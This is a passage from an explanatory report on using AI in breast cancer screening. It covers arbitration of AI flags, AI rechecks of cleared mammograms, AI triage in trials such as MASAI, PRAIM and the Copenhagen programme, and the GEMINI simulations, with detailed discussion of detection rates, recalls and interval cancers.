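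Arbitrators learn within weeks when an AI flag they upheld was a false alarm, but may wait three years to learn that a flag they dismissed was a cancer, so experience will tend to make them too sceptical of AI flags. Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever a reader and the AI disagree. A service could link these notes to later diagnoses and show arbitrators the images again. At the London rate, a service that screens 25,000 women a year would have about 44 dismissed AI flags a year that were followed by a cancer diagnosis, enough for regular teaching sessions. The sessions should also include dismissed flags on healthy women, or arbitrators will learn to recall too many women.

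A second look can also find cancers sooner. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI recheck found 11 extra cancers, four of which had already been through arbitration.

Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to recall when the AI score is very high. This would stop arbitrators from dismissing the AI's highest-scoring flags, but the threshold would have to be extremely high. In the Norwegian data, slightly under 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of scores did not show cancer. Recalling the top 5% would also exceed England's overall recall rate of about 4%, even before counting women flagged only by human readers.

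A stricter limit would avoid that, but human readers also flag many of the highest-scoring cancers. AuntMinnie illustrates two cancers from Stockholm that only the AI flagged. Their scores were 73 and 54, the second barely above the trial's threshold, so a rule for scores over 90 would have helped neither woman. Before adopting such a rule, a service should check its old mammograms for women with very high scores whom it did not recall, and count how many developed cancer where the AI had marked. If few did, it could instead require a third opinion before anyone dismisses a very high score.

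A service could show arbitrators the suspicious areas in one style, without saying whether a person or the AI had marked them. In London, boxes on the images revealed which flags came from the AI, and in Stockholm the arbitrators saw the AI's scores. An easy test on old cases, with half the arbitrators seeing the labels and half not, would show whether arbitrators dismiss AI flags because of what is on the image or because of where the flag came from.

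## Using AI to recheck mammograms that were cleared

AI can also provide an additional read without replacing either human reader. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and arbitration settles their disagreements. The AI then checks the mammograms of women whom the programme does not plan to recall. Experienced readers look again at those it flags and decide whether to recall the women.

Using AI to recheck cleared mammograms can catch cancers that both readers missed, which never go to arbitration under the usual rule. It also rechecks cases that arbitration dismissed. In the invented programme of 10,000 women, the AI would check the 9,380 mammograms that both readers cleared and the 220 dismissed at arbitration. The extra read cannot cancel a recall, so it loses none of the cancers that the normal readings find. But it adds work and recalls, and the programme still needs both human readers.

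Old mammograms are a poor guide to how many extra cancers an AI recheck would find, because women who were not recalled had no further tests at the time. This is partly why reading arrangements with AI appeared to find slightly fewer cancers than two human readers in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a British simulation on about 306,000 mammograms. The best evidence comes from screening services that have used AI to recheck mammograms and recalled women as a result.

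### The Hungarian rollout

MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening institution, introduced the additional read in three phases. It used Mia, an AI system made by the British company Kheiron, which analyzes the four standard images and outlines suspicious areas.

| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening dates | April to September 2021 | April to December 2021 | July 2022 to January 2023 |
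| Sites | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mammograms the AI read | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Rechecked | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Extra recalls | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The extended pilot included the women from the first pilot, so the 1.6 per thousand is not separate evidence. When each woman's screen is counted once, 25,065 screens led to 2,210 rechecks, which resulted in 70 recalls and the detection of 24 extra cancers. That is about one extra cancer per thousand screens, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.6 and 1.4.

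The yield halved in routine use. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The clinic had also raised the AI's threshold to limit the workload, but this explains little of the drop, because 11 of the 13 cancers in the extended pilot scored above an even stricter threshold. The number of reviewers may matter more. Three radiologists looked at every flagged mammogram in the extended pilot, but only one did in routine use. A service with one reviewer should probably expect a yield closer to 0.7 than to 1.4.

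A stricter threshold would have cut the rechecks from 2,210 to 731 and the recalls from 70 to 38, while still finding 21 of the 24 cancers.

Other services may not do as well. The radiologists who did the rechecks read an average of 25,000 mammograms a year, five times the English minimum. Kheiron also paid for the analysis and employed several of the people who carried it out.

During the pilots, the clinic called some women back after they had already received their results. In routine use, it waited for the recheck before giving women their results. Other services should do the same, since a recall is probably more upsetting after an all-clear.

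### The live recheck in Aberdeen

In the GEMINI study, the screening centre in Aberdeen used a newer version of Mia between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI read the mammograms of 10,889 women. A software fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it, and it could not read those of 1,260 more.

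The AI flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom the service had not planned to recall. Panels of two or three senior readers rechecked these women's mammograms, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Routine reading had found 106, so the recheck raised detection by about 10%, or one cancer per thousand women. Because the recheck found so few cancers, the true gain could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand.

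Four of the 11 cancers had been through arbitration, so both readers had cleared the other seven. A service that rechecked only mammograms cleared by both readers would have missed those four.

The panels had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with obviously suspicious ones. The standard came from the British categories for auditing interval cancers. The panel was supposed to recall a woman if a later cancer would be classed as "unsatisfactory" or "satisfactory with learning points".

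| Time spent on the recheck | Women | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the rechecks took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary reading. If each recheck took the midpoint of its time band, the total was about 12 hours of panel time, or 24 to 35 hours of readers' time. That is two or three hours per extra cancer, compared with 11 to 16 hours for an ordinary second reading in England. The recheck takes less time per extra cancer because the AI has already ruled out most of the mammograms.

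The panels gave these main reasons for not recalling the other 1,290 women:

- The area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram (53.6%).
- The marked area looked benign (30.2%).
- The AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel (7.0%).
- The area was a scar or a change left by earlier surgery (2.6%).
- The panel saw nothing there (2.4%).
- Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer (1.6%).

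More than half of these rechecks might have been unnecessary if the AI could have compared images over time. Some features also help reviewers tell false flags from real ones. In the review by Martiniussen and colleagues, 29% of the high-scoring cancers were masses with spiky edges, but none of the 120 high-scoring mammograms from healthy women showed one.

Nobody yet knows whether the Aberdeen panels were right to dismiss so many flags so quickly. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators in London overruled some correct flags. The Aberdeen centre plans to count interval cancers, but the study did not yet have three years of follow-up.

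A stricter threshold would have worked well here too, reducing the rechecks to 896 and the recalls to 45 while missing only one of the 11 cancers.

### Prompting the reader at once

A recheck can also happen while the radiologist is making the first decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a German system that prompts radiologists when they clear a mammogram the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist sees the marked area and can keep or change the decision.

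This software showed prompts for 2,233 of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with it. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of these women. The programme recalled 541 of them and found 204 cancers, or one for every 11 prompts, compared with one for every 92 rechecks in Hungary and 122 in Aberdeen. The German threshold was much stricter, since the AI classed only about 1.5% of mammograms as suspicious enough for a prompt.

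Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is too strong, because the prompt appears after one radiologist clears the mammogram, and the other radiologist may have flagged it anyway. The Hungarian and Aberdeen figures are better evidence of what AI adds to double reading, because the AI was used only after both readers and any arbitration had finished.

American services have tried using AI to recheck mammograms after a single reading. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI sent 8.0% of 208,891 tomosynthesis examinations to a specialist after the first radiologist had decided against recall. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the first radiologist made the final decision. After the change, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per thousand, and recall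 rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

The results cannot be attributed to the specialist review alone, because the first radiologist also began seeing AI marks at the same time. The two groups of women were screened in different periods, and several of the researchers worked for the AI's maker. Still, having a specialist review 8% of examinations adds much less work than a full second reading, so the approach deserves a proper trial in countries that use single reading.

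### How far human and AI errors overlap

An additional AI read is useful only if it catches cancers that people miss. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI flagged 25.0% of 336 interval cancers and 25.1% of 789 next-round cancers on the earlier screening mammograms.

They also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI missed 40 cancers that the two human readers had flagged, but flagged 231 that those readers had missed. Because the first reader was the same in both arrangements, only the second reader had flagged the 40 and only the AI had flagged the 231. Replacing the second reader therefore risks losing the 40 to gain the 231, while adding the AI as an extra reader could gain the 231 without that risk.

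Human readers and AI make usefully different errors. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tested an earlier version of the Aberdeen AI on British mammograms. The AI flagged 31.7% of 293 interval cancers, while the first reader had flagged 7.2%. But it missed 243 of the 1,718 screen-detected cancers (14.1%), while the first reader missed 9.2%.

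Neither comparison is fair, because the human readers' decisions helped determine which cancers were screen-detected. But the 243 missed cancers are a good reason to keep human readers if the aim is to find as many cancers as possible.

AI and human readers may also miss tumours of different sizes. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. Some of the cancers people missed may have grown before anyone diagnosed them, so this is weak evidence that AI is better at detecting large tumours.

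Some cancers are hard for both human readers and AI to detect. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI also missed most of the cancers that the human second reader missed.

The Swiss review *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* suggests that AI helps most when a mammogram shows visible signs of cancer. Radiologists saw something worth further tests in 37 of 119 interval cancers, and the AI gave 51% of those a score of at least 50 out of 100. Only 13% of the other 82 scored that high, about the same share as among women without cancer, so there was little evidence that the AI could detect cancers without visible signs. The Norwegian review of earlier mammograms was more encouraging, since AI sometimes marked the right place years before radiologists could see a reason for recall.

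Only about 11% of the Swiss interval cancers had both a high AI score and no previous consensus discussion. A recheck would bring these cancers to a reviewer's attention for the first time.

The AI score threshold for rechecking mammograms limits how many cancers rechecking can find. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38% of Norwegian interval cancers were in the top 10% of AI scores, but only 8.1% were in the top 1%. A very strict threshold makes each recheck more likely to find a cancer but excludes most interval cancers from rechecking.

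If the AI also clears the mammogram, nobody looks again until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screen. In Kelly and colleagues' data, just under 800 of the 2,001 cancers had been flagged by neither human reader nor the AI. Many of those tumours were probably invisible or did not yet exist. A service with an additional read still has to audit later cancers in women whom the AI cleared, because the recheck gives no information about those cancers.

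### Why a flag is not a detection

Each of the 231 extra cancers in the simulation represents a woman whom the AI flagged and who was later diagnosed. Detecting one of these cancers at the earlier screen would require the AI to mark the right place, the reviewers to agree to recall the woman, and the tests to find the tumour.

Kelly and colleagues found that the AI marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged, and the exact lesion in 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. Reviewers may rightly dismiss a mark in the wrong place.

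Other studies have found the same problem. In the Bergen review by Moshina and colleagues, the AI marked the wrong place in 11 of 46 interval cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with earlier breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. The AI gave raised scores to 10 of 18 interval cancers but marked the actual cancer in only three.

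If about 55% of the 231 flags in the British simulation were in the right place, about 127 cancers remain, or 1.1 per thousand women, which is close to the yield of the live rechecks. The match may be partly luck, because the live services used a different AI and their reviewers surely rejected some correct marks. The services may also have found some cancers that would never have been diagnosed otherwise, which would count as false alarms in a study of old mammograms.

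### Earlier diagnosis, extra recalls and overdiagnosis

Women recalled after a recheck are found to have cancer about as often as those recalled after routine reading, or more often. In Aberdeen, 20% of the women recalled after a recheck had cancer, compared with 22% of those recalled after routine reading. In Hungary, the figures were 34% and about 20%. Each extra cancer found therefore came with four false alarms in Aberdeen and about two in Hungary.

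There were about five extra recalls per thousand women in Aberdeen and three per thousand in Hungary, both above the EDITH trial's limit of two. A programme with a tight limit on recalls would need a stricter threshold or a way to reduce recalls elsewhere, which the GEMINI researchers explored in simulations.

The benefit of rechecking depends on when the cancers would otherwise have been found. In the British data, Google's AI flagged about 84 interval cancers and 198 next-round cancers. If live rechecks find a similar mix, around 70% of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screen anyway. Finding those up to three years sooner may spare some women harsher treatment, but preventing interval cancers is the clearer benefit because they tend to be more serious.

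A service that screens 25,000 women a year might find 25 extra cancers with an additional read. About eight of these would otherwise have been interval cancers, so the yearly number of interval cancers would fall from 75 to 67. Chance alone can change that number by about 17, so the service would need many years of data, or a large trial, to confirm the benefit.

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. In Aberdeen, four of the 11 (36%) were in situ, compared with 22% in routine screening there. But three of those four were high-grade, and all seven invasive cancers were grade 2 or 3, so few of the 11 look harmless. In Hungary, 15 of the 18 extra cancers of known type were invasive.

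The German results are more worrying. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate for in situ cancers was 1.4 per thousand with AI and 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also had more grade 1 cancers and fewer grade 3 cancers. Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, and the software also labelled some mammograms as normal, so the prompts may not account for the whole pattern. But 61 of the 204 cancers found after a prompt were in situ, a higher share than in the group without AI.

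Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the 231 cancers as higher-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade in situ. This is only partly reassuring, because all of those cancers were eventually diagnosed, so the figure would miss any harmless tumour that never was. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, published estimates of overdiagnosis run from about 10% to more than 50%, too wide a range to settle the matter.

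Following women whose AI flags the reviewers rejected could provide better evidence. Eisemann and colleagues propose doing this for the German women whose radiologists kept their decision after a prompt, and Aberdeen has 1,290 women in a similar position. Any cancers the AI correctly marked in these women went untreated. Follow-up would show how many caused symptoms and how many were found at a later screen, although it could not count those that were never detected.

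*Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that no study has yet shown that AI in screening improves survival. The case for an additional read therefore rests on finding cancers earlier for modest extra work. At the stricter thresholds, reviewers would have looked at about 35 mammograms per extra cancer in Hungary and 90 in Aberdeen, compared with roughly 1,220 for an ordinary second reading in England. That is a good use of time for a service that has enough senior readers and can offer the extra women a prompt clinic appointment.

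## Using AI to decide which mammograms get a second human reader

A second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. If AI can identify the mammograms that are very unlikely to show cancer, a programme can assign those to one reader and keep two readers for the rest, which is called AI triage. Most services that use AI triage also show readers the areas the AI has marked as suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much triage itself contributes to the results.

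### Two rules for calling a second reader

A programme can have a second person read a mammogram if the AI's risk score is high (a score rule) or if the AI and the first reader disagree (a disagreement rule).

Suppose an AI system scores mammograms from 1 to 10, and the service counts only a 10 as high. One woman's mammogram scores 3 and another's scores 10.

Under the score rule, the AI scores each mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many radiologists will read it. For example, a mammogram that scores 3 goes to one radiologist, while one that scores 10 goes to two, with arbitration if they disagree.

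Under the disagreement rule, one radiologist first reads both mammograms. If the radiologist clears both, the woman whose mammogram scored 3 gets an all-clear because the AI agrees. A second radiologist reads the mammogram that scored 10 because the AI disagrees.

| AI score | First reader | Score rule | Disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clears | All-clear | All-clear |
| Low | Flags | First reader decides, or asks for a consensus meeting | Second person reads |
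| High | Clears | Second person reads | Second person reads |
| High | Flags | Second person reads | Recall, or second person reads in a stricter version |

The two rules lead to different steps only when the first reader flags the mammogram. The disagreement rule protects better against one person's false alarm on a mammogram that the AI scored low, but its looser version protects less well against a false alarm that the AI shares.

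The two rules also differ in what the first reader knows. The score rule sorts mammograms into separate lists, so a radiologist reading the low-risk list knows that the AI found little suspicious in them and that no second radiologist will read them. The disagreement rule can hide the AI's result until the first reader has decided.

Screening services can combine these rules. In Copenhagen, one radiologist reads low-risk mammograms. If that radiologist and the AI disagree, the mammogram goes to a consensus discussion, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

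### How the MASAI trial worked

The best evidence on the score rule comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers it found. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022 at four sites in southwest Sweden, and the analysis included 105,915 of them. Most were aged 40 to 74 and came for screening every 18 months to two years. The trial set no exclusion criteria in advance, so women with breast implants could join.

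Software assigned each mammogram to a group after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The AI was Transpara version 1.7, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score from 1 to 10.

| AI score | Share of mammograms | Human readings | AI marks |
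|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | None |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Shown |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Shown |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm. They could refer any difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

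Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the MASAI trial. When two radiologists read a mammogram, in either group, the second could see the first one's decision, so the trial did not compare AI with blinded double reading.

The AI failed to process 342 mammograms, and two radiologists read them without it. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the results cover the whole screening process, including cases where the AI failed.

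### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier detection results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
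| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. This is a large gain given that about 90% of the mammograms had only one human reader.

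Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The net increase in invasive cancers was entirely in tumours of up to 2 cm, and mostly in cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and low-grade ones did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the small, invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible, although small invasive tumours can also be harmless.

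The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading would increase the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the interval includes effects from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Because an 18% increase is just within the 20% limit, the trial showed non-inferiority.

The MASAI trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. If both ways of reading led to the same rate of interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, about 40% of the time. A trial would need roughly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

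The AI group had fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but it is not known whether AI was the reason. Some of the publicity overstated this result. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents AI's effect as a fact. Lund University, which ran the trial, gave its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". "Missed" is misleading because many interval cancers are not visible on the screening mammogram.

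The interval cancers in the AI group looked somewhat less dangerous. Fewer were larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48), and fewer were of types other than slow-growing luminal A (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging but could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is stronger evidence, but it does not prove that screening missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity goes up when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women later develop symptoms. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

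By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance, but most are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screen, or never. The next screening round could help to tell these two kinds of cancer apart. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other.

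### Triage or marks

Unlike radiologists in the comparison group, those in the AI group saw risk scores and marks, had instructions to recall most women with the very highest scores, and usually read alone. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences, so it cannot show the effect of triage alone.

The trial would have found the same 76 extra cancers if the AI marks had added 76 and single reading had lost none, or if the marks had added 86 and single reading had lost 10. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI scores and marks, would have separated the two effects.

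The marks, the scores and the recall instruction very likely produced the gain, because removing the second reader could raise detection only by making the remaining reader more careful, and that would hardly raise it by 29%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, also describes some direct evidence that marks help. In AI-STREAM, a study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 5.7 per thousand with AI marks and 5.0 without them, and recall did not change significantly.

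Triage probably led to few missed cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in Norway. If the same was true in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers found by standard reading would have scored below 10. A second reader typically adds about a tenth of the cancers found, so a single reader would miss three or four of those 34. The number may be somewhat higher, because cancers with low scores are probably harder for people to see too.

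*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* also suggests that triage has little effect on detection. It pooled results from several triage arrangements and found a detection rate 2% higher than with standard reading, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 7% higher. But researchers had chosen the thresholds in these studies to keep detection steady, so the result mostly confirms that the thresholds worked as intended.

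A service that adopts triage without the marks should therefore expect to find about as many cancers as before, or slightly fewer, rather than more as in MASAI.

MASAI also took place under favourable conditions, with one model of mammography machine and one experienced team of readers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that there was "a rather low bar to get started", since a region only has to connect the AI to its existing systems. The London test, in which the AI flagged far too many women at first, suggests that this is optimistic. When scores decide how many readers a mammogram gets, upward drift sends too many to two readers, which is expensive but safe, while downward drift can leave cancers with only one reader without anyone noticing. A service should check every week that about a tenth of its mammograms still score 10.

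One of the three groups in Britain's EDITH trial will have AI triage, so that trial should show whether the Swedish results carry over.

### The German study and its selection problem

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. It included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the study did not test triage directly, but its AI sorted mammograms in a way that a screening service could use for triage.

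The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer. The researchers counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI software. This caused a serious problem because some radiologists, who could see in the list of waiting mammograms which ones were tagged normal, read those quickly in the AI software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same viewer.

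As a result, the AI group contained too many easy, healthy cases. The AI tagged 59.4% of mammograms in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore understates how useful the AI was.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All mammograms, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Mammograms tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
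| Mammograms not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| All mammograms, if both groups had the same share of normal tags | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| All mammograms, after the researchers' correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The researchers' correction also accounted for which radiologists had read each mammogram. After correction, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same.

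Most of the estimated gain therefore depends on the correction, which the researchers chose after they learned how the radiologists were behaving. In one of several checks on the correction, they looked for an effect where none should exist and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%. The researchers included staff of Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM makes it more believable that AI support raises detection across many sites and machines, but a skeptic could reasonably give it much less weight than MASAI.

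The normal tags may also have made radiologists less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged mammograms and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. At the rate in the other group, they would have found about 36. Selection could again explain the lower number, since a radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram might have switched viewers. But it also fits the finding by Taib and colleagues that readers miss more cancers when AI has found nothing. This danger is greater under a score rule, because nobody else reads the mammogram.

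### Before and after in Copenhagen

Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark has used AI scores in routine screening to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women aged 50 to 69 screened in roughly the year before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it. One experienced radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two radiologists read the rest with the help of AI marks. Scores of up to 5 out of 10 counted as low until May 2022, when the limit rose to 7.

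| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found | 423 | 480 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |

Recalls fell while detection rose, which makes these figures look even better than MASAI's. However, detection would probably have risen somewhat without AI, because the women in the second period had waited about five months longer since their last mammogram, which gave tumours more time to appear and grow.

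The longer wait may not explain the whole increase. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region of Denmark* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the head of the programme, compares women who had waited for similar lengths of time. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection was 6.4 per thousand before AI and 9.6 with it. Detection was also higher with AI among women with shorter and longer waits, but those differences could be due to chance.

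Some of the fall in recalls may also just be a return to normal, because the 3.09% recall rate in the comparison year was unusually high. According to Vejborg's figures, the region had recalled 2.5% of women in the screening round before the study, about the same as with AI.

The first results also had a short follow-up, with a minimum of 180 days. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the American radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald warned that this was too short to count missed cancers properly. They added that, because the share of in situ cancers had risen, higher detection might not lead to fewer interval cancers.

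A larger follow-up by Lauritzen and others, covering 270,974 women, seems to support them. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before AI to 73.3% with it, and detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per thousand. Lauritzen and others also stress that the "interval cancer ratio" fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. But this ratio is the share of all known cancers that were interval cancers, or 100% minus the sensitivity, so it falls when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

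The interval cancer rate per thousand women is more informative and can be estimated from the published percentages. If 7.8 screen-detected cancers per thousand were 73.3% of the total, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per thousand women with AI. The same calculation gives about 2.8 for the earlier period. Unless the ratio and the detection rate cover different women, the Danish programme found more cancers with AI but did not have fewer interval cancers. This may be partly because the cancers found with AI were more often luminal A, a slow-growing type that is less likely to cause symptoms within two years.

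The main aim of triage in Copenhagen was to save radiologists' time while keeping results stable. An unchanged interval cancer rate is therefore a good result for a programme that stopped doing a second reading for about two-thirds of its women.

### Calling a second reader only after a disagreement

Under the disagreement rule, a mammogram goes to a second human reader only if the AI and the first reader disagree. No trial has yet reported results for this rule in live use, so the evidence comes from simulations. Google ran an early one, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) tested the same rule on 280,594 past cases from seven screening sites in two countries, with mammography machines from four manufacturers.

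In that simulation, the AI counted as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader, whether to recall or to clear. Otherwise, the simulation used the second human reader's original decision, followed by arbitration if the two human readers disagreed. Screening performance was at least non-inferior to that of ordinary double reading on every measure.

The rule also avoids much of the arbitration that replacing a reader with AI would cause. At the simulation's threshold, the AI and the first reader disagreed on 35,199 cases (13%). If the AI had replaced the second reader, all of these would have gone to arbitration. Under the disagreement rule, a second human reader read these cases and agreed with the first reader on 30,143, leaving 5,056 (2%) for arbitration.

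But this filter also removes most of the AI's chance to find additional cancers. If the AI flags a tumour that the first reader missed, and the second reader misses it too, the case ends there. In the simulation, a cancer that both readers had originally missed could never lead to a recall. The rule can therefore reduce work while keeping detection about the same, but it can hardly raise detection unless the second reader sees the AI's marks.

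Real second readers might also behave differently from those in the old records. They would see only disputed cases, which contain a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening. The experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that this would help them notice cancers, but it might also make them flag more healthy women. The simulation's researchers call for studies of this effect.

### The GEMINI simulations

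*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, ran the AI on current mammograms without affecting the ordinary readings, so the researchers could simulate the disagreement rule and combine it with the live recheck that found 11 extra cancers. They specified 17 arrangements in advance and compared two versions of the rule.

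- **Triage:** the AI acts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader.
- **Triage negatives:** the AI acts as the second reader only when both clear the mammogram. A second person reads everything else.

The "triage negatives" strategy did better in the simulations. At one threshold, it found all 106 cancers that routine reading had found and reduced recalls by 12.2%. The roughly 60 recalls it avoided had begun when a second reader flagged a mammogram that both the first reader and the AI had cleared, and none had led to a cancer diagnosis. The looser version, which used a stricter AI threshold, missed one cancer and reduced recalls by 5.8%.

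Losing none of 106 cancers is reassuring, but the true loss could still be as high as about 3%.

The main arrangement combined triage negatives with the live recheck. The recheck alone raised recalls by 11.3%, but triage negatives removed about as many, so the combination found 10.4% more cancers with almost no change in recalls. This would solve the main problem with rechecking for a programme with a tight limit on recalls. Three other combinations reduced recalls by 2.9% to 5.6% and still found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers.

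Small differences in detection are a poor basis for ranking the 17 arrangements. All of them were tested on the same 117 cancers, so one percentage point represents about one woman. The simulations also assumed that people would read mammograms in the same way if the AI took over part of the work. The AI could not read about 10% of the mammograms that reached it, so those women would still need two human readers.

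Of the arrangements tested, triaging negatives with a recheck seems the most attractive in theory, because a second person still reads every suspicious case and AI could still find what people missed. A randomised trial should test it before any service relies on it.

### When no human reads the low-risk mammograms

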